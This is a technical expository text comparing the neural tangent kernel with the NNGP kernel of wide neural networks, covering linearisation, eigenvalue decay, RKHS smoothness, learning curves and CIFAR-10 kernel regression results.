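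For smooth activation functions, the change is usually even smaller. Whether training raises or lowers aᵢ does not depend on aᵢ's initial sign, so aᵢ² rises for about half the neurons and falls for the others, and these changes mostly cancel. This suggests a total change of order 1/n. Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, proved that rate up to logarithmic factors for smooth activation functions and a limited training time.

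In networks with several hidden layers, each weight between two hidden layers moves even less, by about 1/n. There are n² of these weights, so their combined movement still changes the output by an amount of order one.

The hidden activations barely change either. Jacot and colleagues call this somewhat counterintuitive, since researchers generally suppose that hidden layers exist to learn good representations of the data. Training the hidden weights does change the output through their collective effect, but what each neuron computes barely changes, so the similarities between inputs in the hidden layers stay at their initial values.

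### The linearisation theorem

The argument so far has a gap. The weights move little only if the errors shrink quickly enough, and the errors shrink quickly only if the kernel stays close to its initial value. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, closed it for all training times. They compared the network with its first-order Taylor expansion around the initial weights θ₀,

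f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(θ − θ₀),

which is linear in the weights but generally still nonlinear in x. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The loss is the squared loss, and every step of gradient descent uses the whole training set.
- The training set is fixed, with no repeated inputs, while all hidden layers widen together.
- The smallest eigenvalue λ_min of Θ on the training inputs is positive.
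- The learning rate is below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue.
- The activation function has a bounded derivative that does not jump.

Under these conditions, with probability as close to 1 as desired, the outputs of the network and its linearisation differ by at most order 1/√n at every step of training. The empirical NTK also stays within order 1/√n of its initial value, and the total distance the weights travel stays bounded.

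The proof uses a small ball around the initial weights. Inside the ball, the kernel's smallest eigenvalue remains at least a third of λ_min, so the errors decay exponentially and the total movement of the weights is finite. At large enough width, the weights move too little to leave the ball. The kernel therefore stays nearly constant throughout training, and a standard inequality for differential equations then bounds the difference between the outputs.

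For two training inputs 60 degrees apart, the example network's kernel matrix has 2 on the diagonal and 0.942 off it. Its eigenvalues are 2.942 and 1.058, so the theorem's learning-rate condition allows rates up to 0.5. Each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate.

λ_min can be zero. Jacot and colleagues proved that Θ is positive definite for inputs on a sphere, given at least one hidden layer, random biases and an activation function that is not a polynomial. The example network has no biases and fails the condition for some training sets. Its output is the sum of an even function and a linear one, so f(x) − f(−x) is linear in x. On three pairs of opposite points on a circle, the differences at two of the pairs determine the difference at the third, and the network cannot fit arbitrary labels.

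The size of λ_min also affects the width that the proof requires, which grows as 1/λ_min⁴ with everything else fixed. This eigenvalue tends to fall as the training set grows. Huang and Yau guarantee convergence to zero training loss once the width exceeds roughly the cube of the number of examples, with further factors that depend on the smallest eigenvalue. For 50,000 images, the cube alone is about 10¹⁴ neurons per layer. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so they are a poor guide to the width at which the approximation becomes good in practice.

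*Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists four requirements beyond those of the Gaussian process limit: extra scaling factors in the network, an infinitesimal learning rate, infinite training time, and weights that stay near their initial values. This list is too strict for the squared loss, because the theorem allows finite learning rates, holds at every training time, and implies that the weights stay near their initial values. The scaling factors matter more. Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022) note in *Neural Tangent Kernel: A Survey* that under the usual recipe, which omits the factor 1/√n, gradient flow moves the output weights by more than their initial size. Lee, Xiao and colleagues show that linearisation also holds for that recipe when the learning rate is proportional to 1/n.

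### The mean prediction

With a constant kernel, df/dt = −Θ(f − y) is a linear differential equation. Its solution on the training set is

f_t = y + e^(−Θt)(f₀ − y),

so the error along each eigenvector of Θ decays as e^(−λt). The output at a new input x follows by integrating the equation for df(x)/dt:

f_t(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x)ᵀ Θ⁻¹ (I − e^(−Θt)) (y − f₀),

where Θ(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and the training inputs. For gradient descent in discrete steps, (I − ηΘ)ˢ replaces e^(−Θt) after s steps. Initial outputs have mean zero, so averaging over initialisations removes f₀ and leaves the mean prediction

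Θ(x)ᵀ Θ⁻¹ (I − e^(−Θt)) y,  which tends to Θ(x)ᵀ Θ⁻¹ y.

The limit is kernel regression with Θ and ε = 0. Away from the training inputs, each trained network also retains part of its initial function, so the networks vary around this mean.

In the example, with one training input labelled 1, the mean prediction at an input 60 degrees away is 0.471(1 − e^(−2t)). Bayesian inference with K and no noise predicts 0.609. The fully trained network's final prediction is lower, even though Θ(0.5) = 0.942 is larger than K(0.5) = 0.609, because it equals the ratio Θ(0.5)/Θ(1) = 0.942/2, and Θ exceeds K by a larger factor at 1 than at 0.5. A network that trains only its output weights has mean prediction 0.609(1 − e^(−t)). The fully trained network's prediction rises faster at first, at a rate of 0.942 instead of 0.609. But the network also fits the training label twice as fast, and learning stops when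 the training error is gone. The two predictions cross at about t = 1.23, when both are 0.43.

### Comparing the theory with trained networks

Jacot and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on inputs from a circle. After 200 steps, the empirical NTK had grown noticeably at a width of 500 and hardly at all at a width of 10,000. The kernel averaged over initialisations was nearly the same at both widths. On 512 handwritten digits, wider networks followed the predicted path through function space more closely, while narrower ones converged faster. Jacot and colleagues attribute the faster convergence to the growth of the kernel, since multiplying the kernel by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by that constant.

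Lee, Xiao and colleagues measured how far the weights moved in ReLU networks with three hidden layers, trained on 128 digits for 131,072 steps at widths n from 16 to 4,096. The relative change in the input and output weights fell as 1/√n, and the change in the middle layers fell as 1/n. The kernel's relative change was closer to 1/n than to the 1/√n in their theorem. Their proof does not cover ReLU, but the networks still followed the expected scaling.

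The linearised model's formulas also tracked the outputs, losses and even individual weights of a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons throughout training on 256 photographs. Predictions from the empirical NTK at initialisation were more accurate than predictions from Θ. Random initial weights make a finite network's kernel differ from Θ by order 1/√n, and this difference is larger than the change during training.

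Their most demanding comparison used a wide residual network with 1,024 channels, trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in small batches with momentum. A linearised network trained the same way closely matched its outputs, loss and accuracy. This training setup goes well beyond the conditions of the theorem, but the result covers only one architecture at an unusually large width. In their smaller experiments, the gap between a network and its linearisation grew with the size of the training set and shrank with width. The agreement was also less reliable for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. With this loss, some outputs grow without limit late in training, and narrow networks drifted far from their linearisations.

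### Training only some of the layers

The earlier layers add the term Θ_{l−1}K̇_l to K. This term is a product of two positive semidefinite kernels, so it is also positive semidefinite, and adding it cannot lower the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix on any training set. Its individual entries can still be negative.

If gradient descent trains only the last layer, the kernel loses the terms from the earlier layers' weights and equals K. The network is linear in the weights being trained at any width, so this case needs no linearisation theorem. Lee, Xiao and colleagues show that at infinite width the network's mean prediction converges to the noise-free NNGP posterior mean.

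The kernel for training any subset of the layers is the sum of those layers' contributions. In the example with one hidden layer, training only the output weights predicts 0.609 at ρ = 0.5, training only the hidden weights predicts 0.333, and training both predicts the average, 0.471. With two hidden layers, training one layer at a time, from the output layer back to the first hidden layer, predicts 0.684, 0.431 and 0.236, and training all three predicts 0.451. This averaging depends on having a single training example and equal contributions from the layers at ρ = 1. Layers further from the output generalize less to inputs away from the training input.

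The extra term does not change the mean when the activation function is φ(u) = u and there are no biases. Θ is then a constant multiple of K, and the constant cancels in Θ(x)ᵀΘ⁻¹y.

### Why Θ is the more local kernel

A kernel is more local if its value falls faster, relative to its value at identical inputs, as two inputs move apart. For inputs of length 1 and one hidden layer without biases, the comparison holds for any activation function. Jacot and colleagues use the fact that K can be written as a power series in the cosine, K(ρ) = Σₖ cₖρᵏ, with no negative coefficients. Since K̇ is the derivative of K with respect to ρ,

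Θ(ρ) = K(ρ) + ρ K̇(ρ) = Σₖ (k + 1) cₖ ρᵏ.

High powers of ρ are close to zero unless the inputs nearly coincide. At ρ = 0.5, the fifth power is 0.03. These powers have more weight in Θ than in K, so the prediction from one training example falls off faster under Θ at every angle up to 90 degrees. The only exceptions are kernels with a single power of ρ, such as the linear kernel.

For ReLU, the difference between K and Θ is clearest at small angles. When the input turns by a small angle, neurons near their threshold switch on or off. Their activations are close to zero, so the switch barely changes K, but the derivative φ′ jumps between 0 and 1. K̇ therefore falls in proportion to the angle, while K falls in proportion to the square of the angle. Five degrees away from a training example labelled 1, the prediction is 0.996 under K and 0.982 under Θ.

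Locality makes nearby inputs easier to tell apart. For the two training inputs 60 degrees apart, the part of the labels that differs between them has eigenvalue 1.058 under Θ and 0.391 under K. Training all the weights reduces the error in that part to 1% of its initial value by t = 4.4, whereas training only the output weights takes until t = 11.8.

Depth widens the gap between the kernels. The table gives the prediction at ρ = 0.5 from one example labelled 1.

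| Hidden layers | Prediction under K | Prediction under Θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Under K, all inputs become nearly indistinguishable as the network gets deeper, and the kernel matrix on the training set becomes nearly singular. In Θ, the early layers' contributions are multiplied by many factors of K̇, each below 1 when the inputs differ. Expanding the recursion at large depth shows that Θ(ρ)/Θ(1) approaches 1/4 for every pair of different inputs. The matrix of Θ stays invertible, so gradient descent can still fit every label, but Θ no longer distinguishes near inputs from far ones. In this limit, the mean prediction from m training examples is Σᵢ yᵢ/(m + 3) at every new input, which is close to the average label.

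## Which functions each kernel learns easily

The locality of Θ can also be described in terms of whole functions. We can write the target as a sum Σᵢ cᵢψᵢ of a kernel's eigenfunctions. Gradient descent and kernel regression both learn the components with larger eigenvalues more easily, so we can compare K with Θ by comparing their eigenvalues.

### Eigenvalues, training time and examples

On m random training inputs, the large eigenvalues of the m × m kernel matrix are close to mλᵢ. Under gradient flow, the error in component i shrinks roughly as e^(−mλᵢt), so a component whose eigenvalue is a hundredth of another's takes about a hundred times as long to fit. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019) proves this pattern for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

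The number of examples has a similar effect. If the labels carry noise of variance σ², m of them determine the coefficient cᵢ with an error variance of about σ²/m. The Gaussian process prior gives cᵢ a variance of λᵢ, so the posterior mean recovers a fraction λᵢ/(λᵢ + σ²/m) of it on average. Cohen, Malka and Ringel (2020), in *Learning curves for deep neural networks*, point out that this textbook approximation breaks down without noise, because at σ² = 0 it predicts perfect recovery of every coefficient from a single example.

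The approximation leaves out the confusion between components. A few random inputs cannot tell a rapidly varying component from noise, so every component that the data have not yet resolved acts as extra noise on the others. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan derived a formula that includes this effect with methods from statistical physics, and Simon and colleagues derived it again in a simpler way. The fraction of component i that kernel regression recovers is

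Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ),  with κ = [ε + Σⱼ (1 − Lⱼ)λⱼ]/m.

The constant κ replaces σ²/m. Its numerator contains the regularisation constant ε and the prior variance of everything still unlearned. The expected squared error on a new noisy label is

E = m/(m − Σᵢ Lᵢ²) · [Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)² cᵢ² + σ²].

Subtracting σ² gives the error relative to the true function. The formula is an approximation because it treats the eigenfunctions' values at random inputs as independent Gaussian variables. Rearranging the equation for κ gives Σᵢ Lᵢ = m − ε/κ. The fractions Lᵢ therefore add up to at most m, the number of examples, and to exactly m when ε = 0, so a kernel that learns one component faster must learn others more slowly.

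For example, a kernel could have 111 eigenfunctions, one with eigenvalue 1, ten with 0.1 and a hundred with 0.01. If ε and σ² are zero, the equation gives κ = 0.1 with 15 examples and κ ≈ 0.01 with 60. The table shows the fraction learned and the error when the target is a single eigenfunction of variance 1.

| Eigenvalue | Fraction learned, m = 15 | Error, m = 15 | Fraction learned, m = 60 | Error, m = 60 |
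|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.011 | 0.99 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.019 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.14 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

With 15 examples, kernel regression on the targets with the smallest eigenvalue does worse than predicting zero everywhere, which would have an error of 1. It fits all 15 labels exactly, but mostly with the wrong eigenfunctions, which add errors between the training inputs.

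### The eigenvalues on a circle

For inputs of length 1, both K and Θ depend only on the cosine ρ between the inputs. If the inputs are uniformly distributed on the sphere, all such kernels have the same eigenfunctions, the spherical harmonics. These polynomials are the sphere's counterpart to sines and cosines on a circle. Each harmonic has a degree k, which acts as its frequency, and all harmonics of the same degree share an eigenvalue. K and Θ therefore differ only in the eigenvalue they give each degree.

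On a circle the eigenvalues of the example network, with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and no biases, have a closed form. Integrating the two kernels against cos kθ, where θ is the angle between the inputs, gives for every even k ≥ 2

λ_k(K) = 4/[π²(k² − 1)²]  and  λ_k(Θ) = 2(k² + 3)/[π²(k² − 1)²].

| Frequency k | Eigenvalue under K | Eigenvalue under Θ | Ratio Θ/K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.405 | 0.608 | 1.5 |
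| 1 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.0450 | 0.158 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.00180 | 0.0171 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 0.0000414 | 0.00213 | 51.5 |
| 20 | 0.0000025 | 0.00051 | 201.5 |

The ratio is (k² + 3)/2, so the two kernels' eigenvalues are similar for low-frequency waves and differ by orders of magnitude for high-frequency ones. With 100 evenly spaced training inputs, gradient flow under Θ reduces the error to 1% of its initial value by t = 0.3 for the k = 2 wave and by t = 22 for the k = 10 wave. Under K, which corresponds to training only the output weights, the times are 1.0 and about 1,100.

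Both eigenvalues are exactly zero at odd frequencies of 3 and above, so this network cannot learn any part of cos 3θ, however many examples it is trained on.

### Where the difference comes from

The rate at which the eigenvalues fall depends on how smooth the kernel is where the two inputs coincide. Near θ = 0,

Θ = 2 − θ/π + …  and  K = 1 − θ²/2 + θ³/(3π) + …,

where θ is the size of the angle, regardless of direction. As a function of a signed angle, Θ has a corner at zero, because its slope jumps from +1/π to −1/π. K has no corner there. Its slope and curvature are continuous, and only its third derivative jumps.

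The eigenvalue at frequency k is the integral of the kernel times cos kθ. Each integration by parts divides by k and differentiates the kernel once, until a jump in a derivative leaves a boundary term. For Θ, the corner produces this term after two integrations, so the eigenvalues fall like k⁻². For K, the term appears only after four, so the eigenvalues fall like k⁻⁴.

The corner comes from training the hidden weights, whose contribution to the kernel, ρK̇, contains the factor K̇ = 1 − θ/π.

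Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, prove a general version for a sphere in d dimensions. They write the kernel as a function of t = 1 − ρ and look for the smallest power t^ν in its expansion that is not a whole number. The eigenvalues then fall like k^(−d − 2ν + 1). The expansions are

Θ(1 − t) = 2 − (√2/π) t^(1/2) + …  and  K(1 − t) = 1 − t + (2√2/3π) t^(3/2) + …

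For Θ, the exponent ν is 1/2, which gives k^(−d). For K, it is 3/2, which gives k^(−d−2). The two rates differ by a factor of k² in every dimension, as on the circle, where d = 2.

The theorem also explains why the eigenvalues at odd frequencies are zero. Θ has a second corner of the same strength at the opposite point, ρ = −1, so the expansion has to include that point too. The contributions of the two corners add for even k and cancel for odd k. Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, had already found the zero eigenvalues and the rate k^(−d) for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. With two or more hidden layers, the irregularity at ρ = −1 is weaker than the one at ρ = 1, so the two no longer cancel for odd k, and the eigenvalues are positive at both even and odd degrees.

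Biases also remove the zero eigenvalues, but the two kernels need different kinds. If a network with one hidden layer trains biases that start at zero, the gradient with respect to the hidden biases adds a term K̇ to Θ. On the circle, K̇ has eigenvalues 2/(π²k²) at exactly the odd frequencies k. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels (2020)* proves that the ReLU NTK with such biases has no zero eigenvalues at any depth. K does not change, because biases that start at zero do not affect the random functions at initialisation. Holzmüller and Schölpple show that K loses its zero eigenvalues only if the biases are random at initialisation. Gradient descent on the whole network can therefore learn cos 3θ with zero-initialised biases, but Bayesian inference with K cannot.

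### Smoothness and the RKHS

On the circle, a wave with k = 10 and variance 1 has a squared RKHS norm of about 470 under Θ and 24,000 under K. The RKHS of K is smaller because it contains only functions whose rapidly varying components are very weak.

Sobolev spaces make this precise. The Sobolev space of order r contains the functions whose derivatives up to order r are square-integrable, and the definition extends to fractional r. Eigenvalues that fall like k^(−2r) correspond to order r. On the sphere in d dimensions, leaving aside the parity restriction, the RKHS of Θ for ReLU networks has order d/2 and the RKHS of K has order d/2 + 1, so functions in the RKHS of K must have one more square-integrable derivative.

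On the circle, the angular distance to the nearer of two opposite points is a function with corners, and its Fourier coefficients fall like 1/k². Its squared norm under Θ is finite because it is a sum of terms proportional to 1/k². Under K the terms do not shrink, so the squared norm is infinite. A function with a jump, such as a square wave, has infinite norm under both kernels.

Kernel regression can still approximate functions outside the RKHS, but the norm of the approximation grows as the error shrinks. Bietti and Mairal bound this growth for even functions on the sphere that are Lipschitz, meaning their slope is bounded. In ten dimensions, halving the largest error multiplies their bound by 16 for Θ and by 32 for K, ignoring logarithmic factors.

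Functions in the RKHS of K are correspondingly more stable. The change in a function of norm 1 between two inputs is at most the distance between the inputs' feature vectors. For small angles θ, that distance is about θ for K and about √(2θ/π) for Θ. Turning an input by one degree can change the output of a function of norm 1 by at most 0.017 under K, and by as much as 0.11 under Θ. Bietti and Mairal observed the same contrast for convolutional networks with two hidden layers. As they slightly deformed images of digits, the distance between the feature vectors of the deformed and original images grew faster under the NTK than under the kernel from training only the last layer. They note that a finite network's function lies in neither RKHS, so these guarantees apply to the infinite-width limit and may not hold for the network.

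Draws from the corresponding Gaussian processes differ in the same way. On the circle, a draw with covariance Θ has Fourier coefficients of typical size 1/k, so it is about as rough as a Brownian path. A draw with covariance K has coefficients of typical size 1/k² and is one derivative smoother.

### The Laplace kernel and the role of depth

The Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/h), is defined without reference to neural networks. On the sphere, ‖x − x′‖ = √(2t), so near t = 0 the kernel is 1 − √(2t)/h + …, with the same exponent of 1/2 as Θ. It therefore has the same rate of eigenvalue decay and the same RKHS. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* gives a lower bound on the eigenvalues of the deep ReLU NTK, showing that they decay no faster than those of the Laplace kernel. Bietti and Bach later proved the matching upper bound, and *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and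 Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS* (2020) proved it by a different method. K has the same RKHS as the Matérn kernel of order 3/2, which is common in Gaussian process regression.

Two kernels with the same RKHS assign finite norm to the same functions, but their norms can differ by any constant factor, so they can give different predictions on the same dataset.

The expansions also show why adding ReLU layers does not enlarge the RKHS. Applying the recursion for K once more substitutes the expansion 1 − t + c t^(3/2) into itself, which gives 1 − t + 2c t^(3/2) + …, so the coefficient doubles and the exponent stays the same. After l hidden layers the coefficient is l times as large. The corner of Θ, rescaled to equal 1 at identical inputs, also becomes l times as sharp as with one hidden layer. Depth therefore raises the eigenvalues at very high frequencies by a constant factor but leaves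 the powers k^(−d) and k^(−d−2) unchanged.

Bietti and Bach take this as evidence that kernels cannot explain why deep fully connected networks work better than shallow ones. In one experiment, they fitted a smooth target by ridge regression on random ReLU features, with the number of features equal to the square root of the number of examples. One layer of random features gave a lower error than two, although it used fewer weights. Their result concerns fully connected ReLU networks and does not rule out benefits of depth for other architectures.

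If the neurons instead use a step activation, which outputs 0 or 1, the exponent ν for K is 1/2^h with h hidden layers, so the kernel becomes rougher with every layer. As h grows, the eigenvalue decay approaches k^(−d+1), the slowest possible for a kernel on the sphere. This enlarges the RKHS but has little practical use, because the step function has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot train the layers below it.

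### Other activation functions

Most activation functions in use are smooth everywhere except possibly at zero. Holzmüller and Schölpple determined the RKHS for this class. Let s be the order of the lowest-order derivative that jumps at zero, which is 1 for ReLU. In d input dimensions, the eigenvalues fall like k^(−d−2s) for the NNGP kernel K and k^(−d−2s+2) for the NTK Θ. These rates hold for networks with random biases, and for bias-free networks with at least two hidden layers, if the activation function is neither even nor odd.

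| Activation function | s | Decay under K | Decay under Θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, SELU | 1 | k^(−d−2) | k^(−d) |
| ELU with α = 1, squared ReLU | 2 | k^(−d−4) | k^(−d−2) |
| tanh, sigmoid, GELU, SiLU | none | faster than any power | faster than any power |
| polynomial of degree p, h hidden layers | none | zero above degree p^h | zero above degree p^h |

When s is finite, functions in the RKHS of K must have one more derivative than functions in the RKHS of Θ, and depth changes neither RKHS. Changing the activation function can shift the eigenvalues as much as switching between the two kernels. For example, the NTK of a network with ELU activations (α = 1), a smoothed version of ReLU, has the same RKHS as the NNGP kernel of a ReLU network.

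For tanh, GELU and other infinitely smooth activations, every eigenvalue is positive if the network has biases, but the eigenvalues fall so fast that the RKHS contains only very smooth functions. Polynomial activations are the exception to the rule about depth. A network with quadratic activations can represent polynomials of degree up to 8 with three hidden layers and up to 16 with four. With polynomial activations, both kernels have the same RKHS, which contains only polynomials.

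### Effective dimension

Another way to compare the kernels is to count the basis functions needed to approximate them. Takhanov (2026), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensions of Data in Kernel Learning*, studies how well a space of N basis functions can approximate all the functions K(x, ·), one for each input x. If the worst error falls like N^(−1/D), then D is the kernel's effective dimension. A larger D means the kernel spreads its weight over more functions.

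D follows from the eigenvalue rates. The sphere has about k^(d−1) harmonics of degree up to k, so the N-th largest eigenvalue of the ReLU NTK falls like N^(−1 − 1/(d−1)), and the sum of the eigenvalues after it falls like N^(−1/(d−1)). The error is the square root of this sum, so D = 2(d − 1). The same calculation for K gives D = 2(d − 1)/3, a third as large.

Takhanov also estimated the effective dimension D numerically for kernels from ReLU networks with a width of 1,000. The estimate for the NTK was about twice that for the NNGP kernel. The theoretical ratio is three, and the difference probably comes more from the measurement than from the kernels. Takhanov attributes the NTK's low estimates to the finite width and the limited number of sample points. Separate estimates with the exact infinite-width kernels matched the theory well for inputs of up to five dimensions.

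For regression restricted to functions of norm at most 1, Takhanov proves that the excess error falls at least about as fast as m^(−(2 + D)/(2 + 2D)), where D is the effective dimension. In four input dimensions this gives m^(−0.57) for Θ and m^(−0.67) for K. The bound favours K, but the excess error is measured relative to the best function of norm at most 1 in each kernel's own RKHS. If the target is rough, the best such function for K may fit it poorly.

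These results assume inputs on a sphere or another regular domain. El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks*, show that for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and biases, the RKHS of the NTK is also a Sobolev space on balls, cubes and similar domains. In p dimensions its order is (p + 1)/2, the counterpart of d/2 on the sphere. Results may be better for data on irregular sets. Takhanov estimated an effective dimension of 4.25 for the Laplace kernel on a Menger sponge, a fractal whose geometry alone would allow 5.45.

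### Rough targets, smooth targets and noise

The learning-curve formula shows when each kernel has lower error. The table gives each kernel's approximate error relative to the true function on the circle, for a target of variance 1, with 100 examples, label noise of variance 0.1, and ε = 0.1. Θ is divided by 2 so that both kernels equal 1 at identical inputs.

| Target | Error under K | Error under Θ |
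|---|---|---|
| Wave with k = 2 | 0.007 | 0.011 |
| Wave with k = 10 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

For the slow wave, nearly all the error comes from fitting the noise. Θ gives more weight to fast waves, so it fits more of the noise, and its error is about 1.6 times as large as K's. For the fast wave, K has learned almost nothing, while Θ has learned nearly half of the coefficient. K would need about 2,400 examples to learn half of it, and Θ about 110.

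Bietti and Mairal describe the same trade-off in general terms. The larger RKHS of Θ can help when data are plentiful. When data are scarce, it can increase the error, and a smoother kernel or stronger regularisation may be better.

Much weaker regularisation (a smaller ε) could make up for part of the difference by letting K learn the fast wave from fewer examples. Bietti and Bach tested this in four dimensions on a target that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a cap on the sphere. When they tuned ε over a wide range, K, Θ and the Laplace kernel all improved at similar rates as the number of examples grew. When they ruled out very small values of ε, Θ and the Laplace kernel did better than K on large samples. A tiny ε corresponds to a very long run of gradient descent, so the advantage of Θ on rough targets is mainly that it needs shorter training, and less that it can reach a lower error.

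El Khoury and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for Θ by stopping gradient descent early, which has much the same effect as a larger ε. With a suitable stopping time and a sufficiently wide network, the error falls at the best possible rate for targets of a given smoothness, up to logarithmic factors. In their two-dimensional experiments, the squared error falls like m^(−0.51) for the roughest targets and m^(−0.59) for the smoothest.

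Bietti and Bach found K slightly more accurate than Θ on two sets of simple images, and they suggest this may be because smooth targets are common in practice.

### The barrier for polynomials in many dimensions

The two kernels are more similar in high dimensions, where the degree-k eigenvalue depends almost entirely on the coefficient of ρᵏ in the kernel's power series. That coefficient is k + 1 times as large in Θ as in K, so the ratio of Θ's eigenvalue to K's grows only from 1 for constants to 3 for quadratics and 5 for quartics. Rescaling Θ to equal 1 at identical inputs halves these ratios. The power laws k^(−d) and k^(−d−2) describe degrees far above the dimension, and when d is in the hundreds, no realistic dataset is large enough to learn components of such high degree.

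The coefficient of ρᵏ is also the kernel's total weight on polynomials of degree k, and all the harmonics of that degree share it equally. Xiao and Pennington (2022), in *Synergy and Symmetry in Deep Learning*, note that there are about dᵏ polynomials of degree k in d dimensions. In 100 dimensions, for example, there are 5,049 harmonics of degree 2 and about 4.4 million of degree 4. Each eigenvalue is therefore of order d^(−k), a scaling that Cohen and colleagues also use in their analysis.

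The barrier follows from the rule that the learned fractions add up to at most m, the number of examples. A kernel that depends only on ρ must learn all harmonics of the same degree equally well, so the fraction it learns of each is at most m divided by the number of harmonics of that degree. With 50,000 examples in 100 dimensions, this limit is 1.1% for degree 4. The full formula with ε = 0 gives about 98% of a quadratic harmonic and 0.6% of a quartic one under K, and about 95% and 0.3% under Θ.

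Ghorbani and colleagues proved a general version of this result for inputs on a sphere. With clearly more than dᵏ examples but clearly fewer than d^(k+1), kernel regression recovers the part of the target with degree at most k and none of the rest. Changing the activation function or depth does not remove this limit, because every fully connected network with Gaussian weights has a kernel that depends only on ρ when the inputs have length 1.

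The unlearned components add to ε in the formula, so kernel regression in high dimensions behaves as if it had some regularisation even when it fits every label exactly. For the bias-free ReLU network, degrees 4 and above hold about 2% of the total weight of K and about 10% of the weight of Θ. Cohen and colleagues use the same idea to analyse the NTK without label noise, cutting off the kernel's power series at some degree and compensating for the missing terms with an effective noise.

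The barrier applies even to targets that are simple in other ways. A quartic polynomial of a single projection w·x has only d unknown numbers, the entries of w, but a fixed kernel needs about as many examples for it as for any other quartic, because the kernel treats all directions alike and cannot concentrate its weight on w. A network whose hidden neurons can align with w during training can learn the target from far fewer examples.

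Xiao and Pennington point out that applying the same rotation to the vector of pixel values of every training and test image leaves the predictions of any fully connected kernel unchanged, even though a random rotation makes a photograph look like noise. The kernel therefore makes no use of which pixels are next to each other. Convolutional kernels do, because they compare small patches of the image.

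## How the two kernels compare on real data

The eigenvalue analysis suggests that K should do better on smooth targets and noisy labels, and Θ on rough targets. It also suggests that the difference should be modest in high dimensions, and even a 32 × 32 colour photograph has 3,072 input values. The largest early test on such data is in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020), which mainly uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 photographs of this size in ten classes.

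### Both kernels on CIFAR-10

They used 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing, and treated classification as regression. All the networks had ReLU activations, with weight variances on the critical line and small biases. There were three architectures:

- a fully connected network with three layers;
- a convolutional network with eight layers that flattens its last hidden layer, so that every position in the image has its own output weights;
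- the same convolutional network with global average pooling, which averages each channel (the convolutional counterpart of a neuron) over all positions before applying the output weights.

For each architecture, they computed K and Θ for the infinitely wide network and solved the regression exactly on the whole training set. They repeated this after ZCA whitening, a linear transformation that reduces the correlations between pixels, and after adding randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images (data augmentation). The table gives test accuracy in percent, with Θ in the NTK parametrisation.

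| Architecture | Preprocessing | K | Θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | none | 58.6 | 58.3 |
| Fully connected | whitening | 59.7 | 59.7 |
| Fully connected | whitening and augmentation | 62.4 | 61.5 |
| Convolutional, flattened | none | 66.7 | 66.8 |
| Convolutional, flattened | whitening | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Convolutional, flattened | whitening and augmentation | 73.2 | 70.5 |
| Convolutional, pooled | none | 78.0 | 77.0 |
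| Convolutional, pooled | whitening | 83.5 | 83.2 |
| Convolutional, pooled | whitening and augmentation | 84.8 | 83.7 |

Accuracy measured on 10,000 test images has a sampling error of 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points, so most of the differences in the rows without augmentation are too small to mean much individually. The evidence for K is that it was usually ahead. It was also usually ahead on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing). With augmentation, K had a clearer lead of 0.9 to 2.7 points.

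Most people had expected Θ to do better. It is the kernel for training all the layers, while K is the kernel for training only the last one, so researchers had come to think of the NNGP as a "weakly-trained" network. Several studies of infinite networks had reported results for Θ without trying K. But the intuition that more training should help comes from finite networks, whose hidden layers can learn useful features. At infinite width, the hidden layers keep their initial representations even when gradient descent trains them. Training them only adds a fixed term to the kernel, which shifts weight towards rapidly varying functions. This helps only if the target contains enough of those functions.

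### Regularisation and numerical precision

The comparison depends on how carefully one chooses the regularisation constant. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues replaced the kernel matrix K with K + ε(tr K/m)I, where tr K/m is the average of the diagonal entries, and did the same for Θ. This scaling makes values of ε comparable between kernels of different overall size. For each kernel, they tried ε = 0 and 14 values between 10⁻⁷ and 100, and kept the one with the best validation accuracy.

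Comparing the two kernels at the same ε would be unfair. The components that the data cannot resolve act as extra regularisation, and Θ has more of its weight on them, so an ε that is about right for Θ may be too small for K.

Early stopping of gradient descent works much like a larger ε. In the experiments with Θ, stopping at time t gave about the same accuracy as an ε proportional to 1/t. Some regularisation usually gave better accuracy than an exact fit.

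The largest gaps between K and Θ in the table come from the runs with data augmentation, the only rows in which ε was left at zero instead of being tuned.

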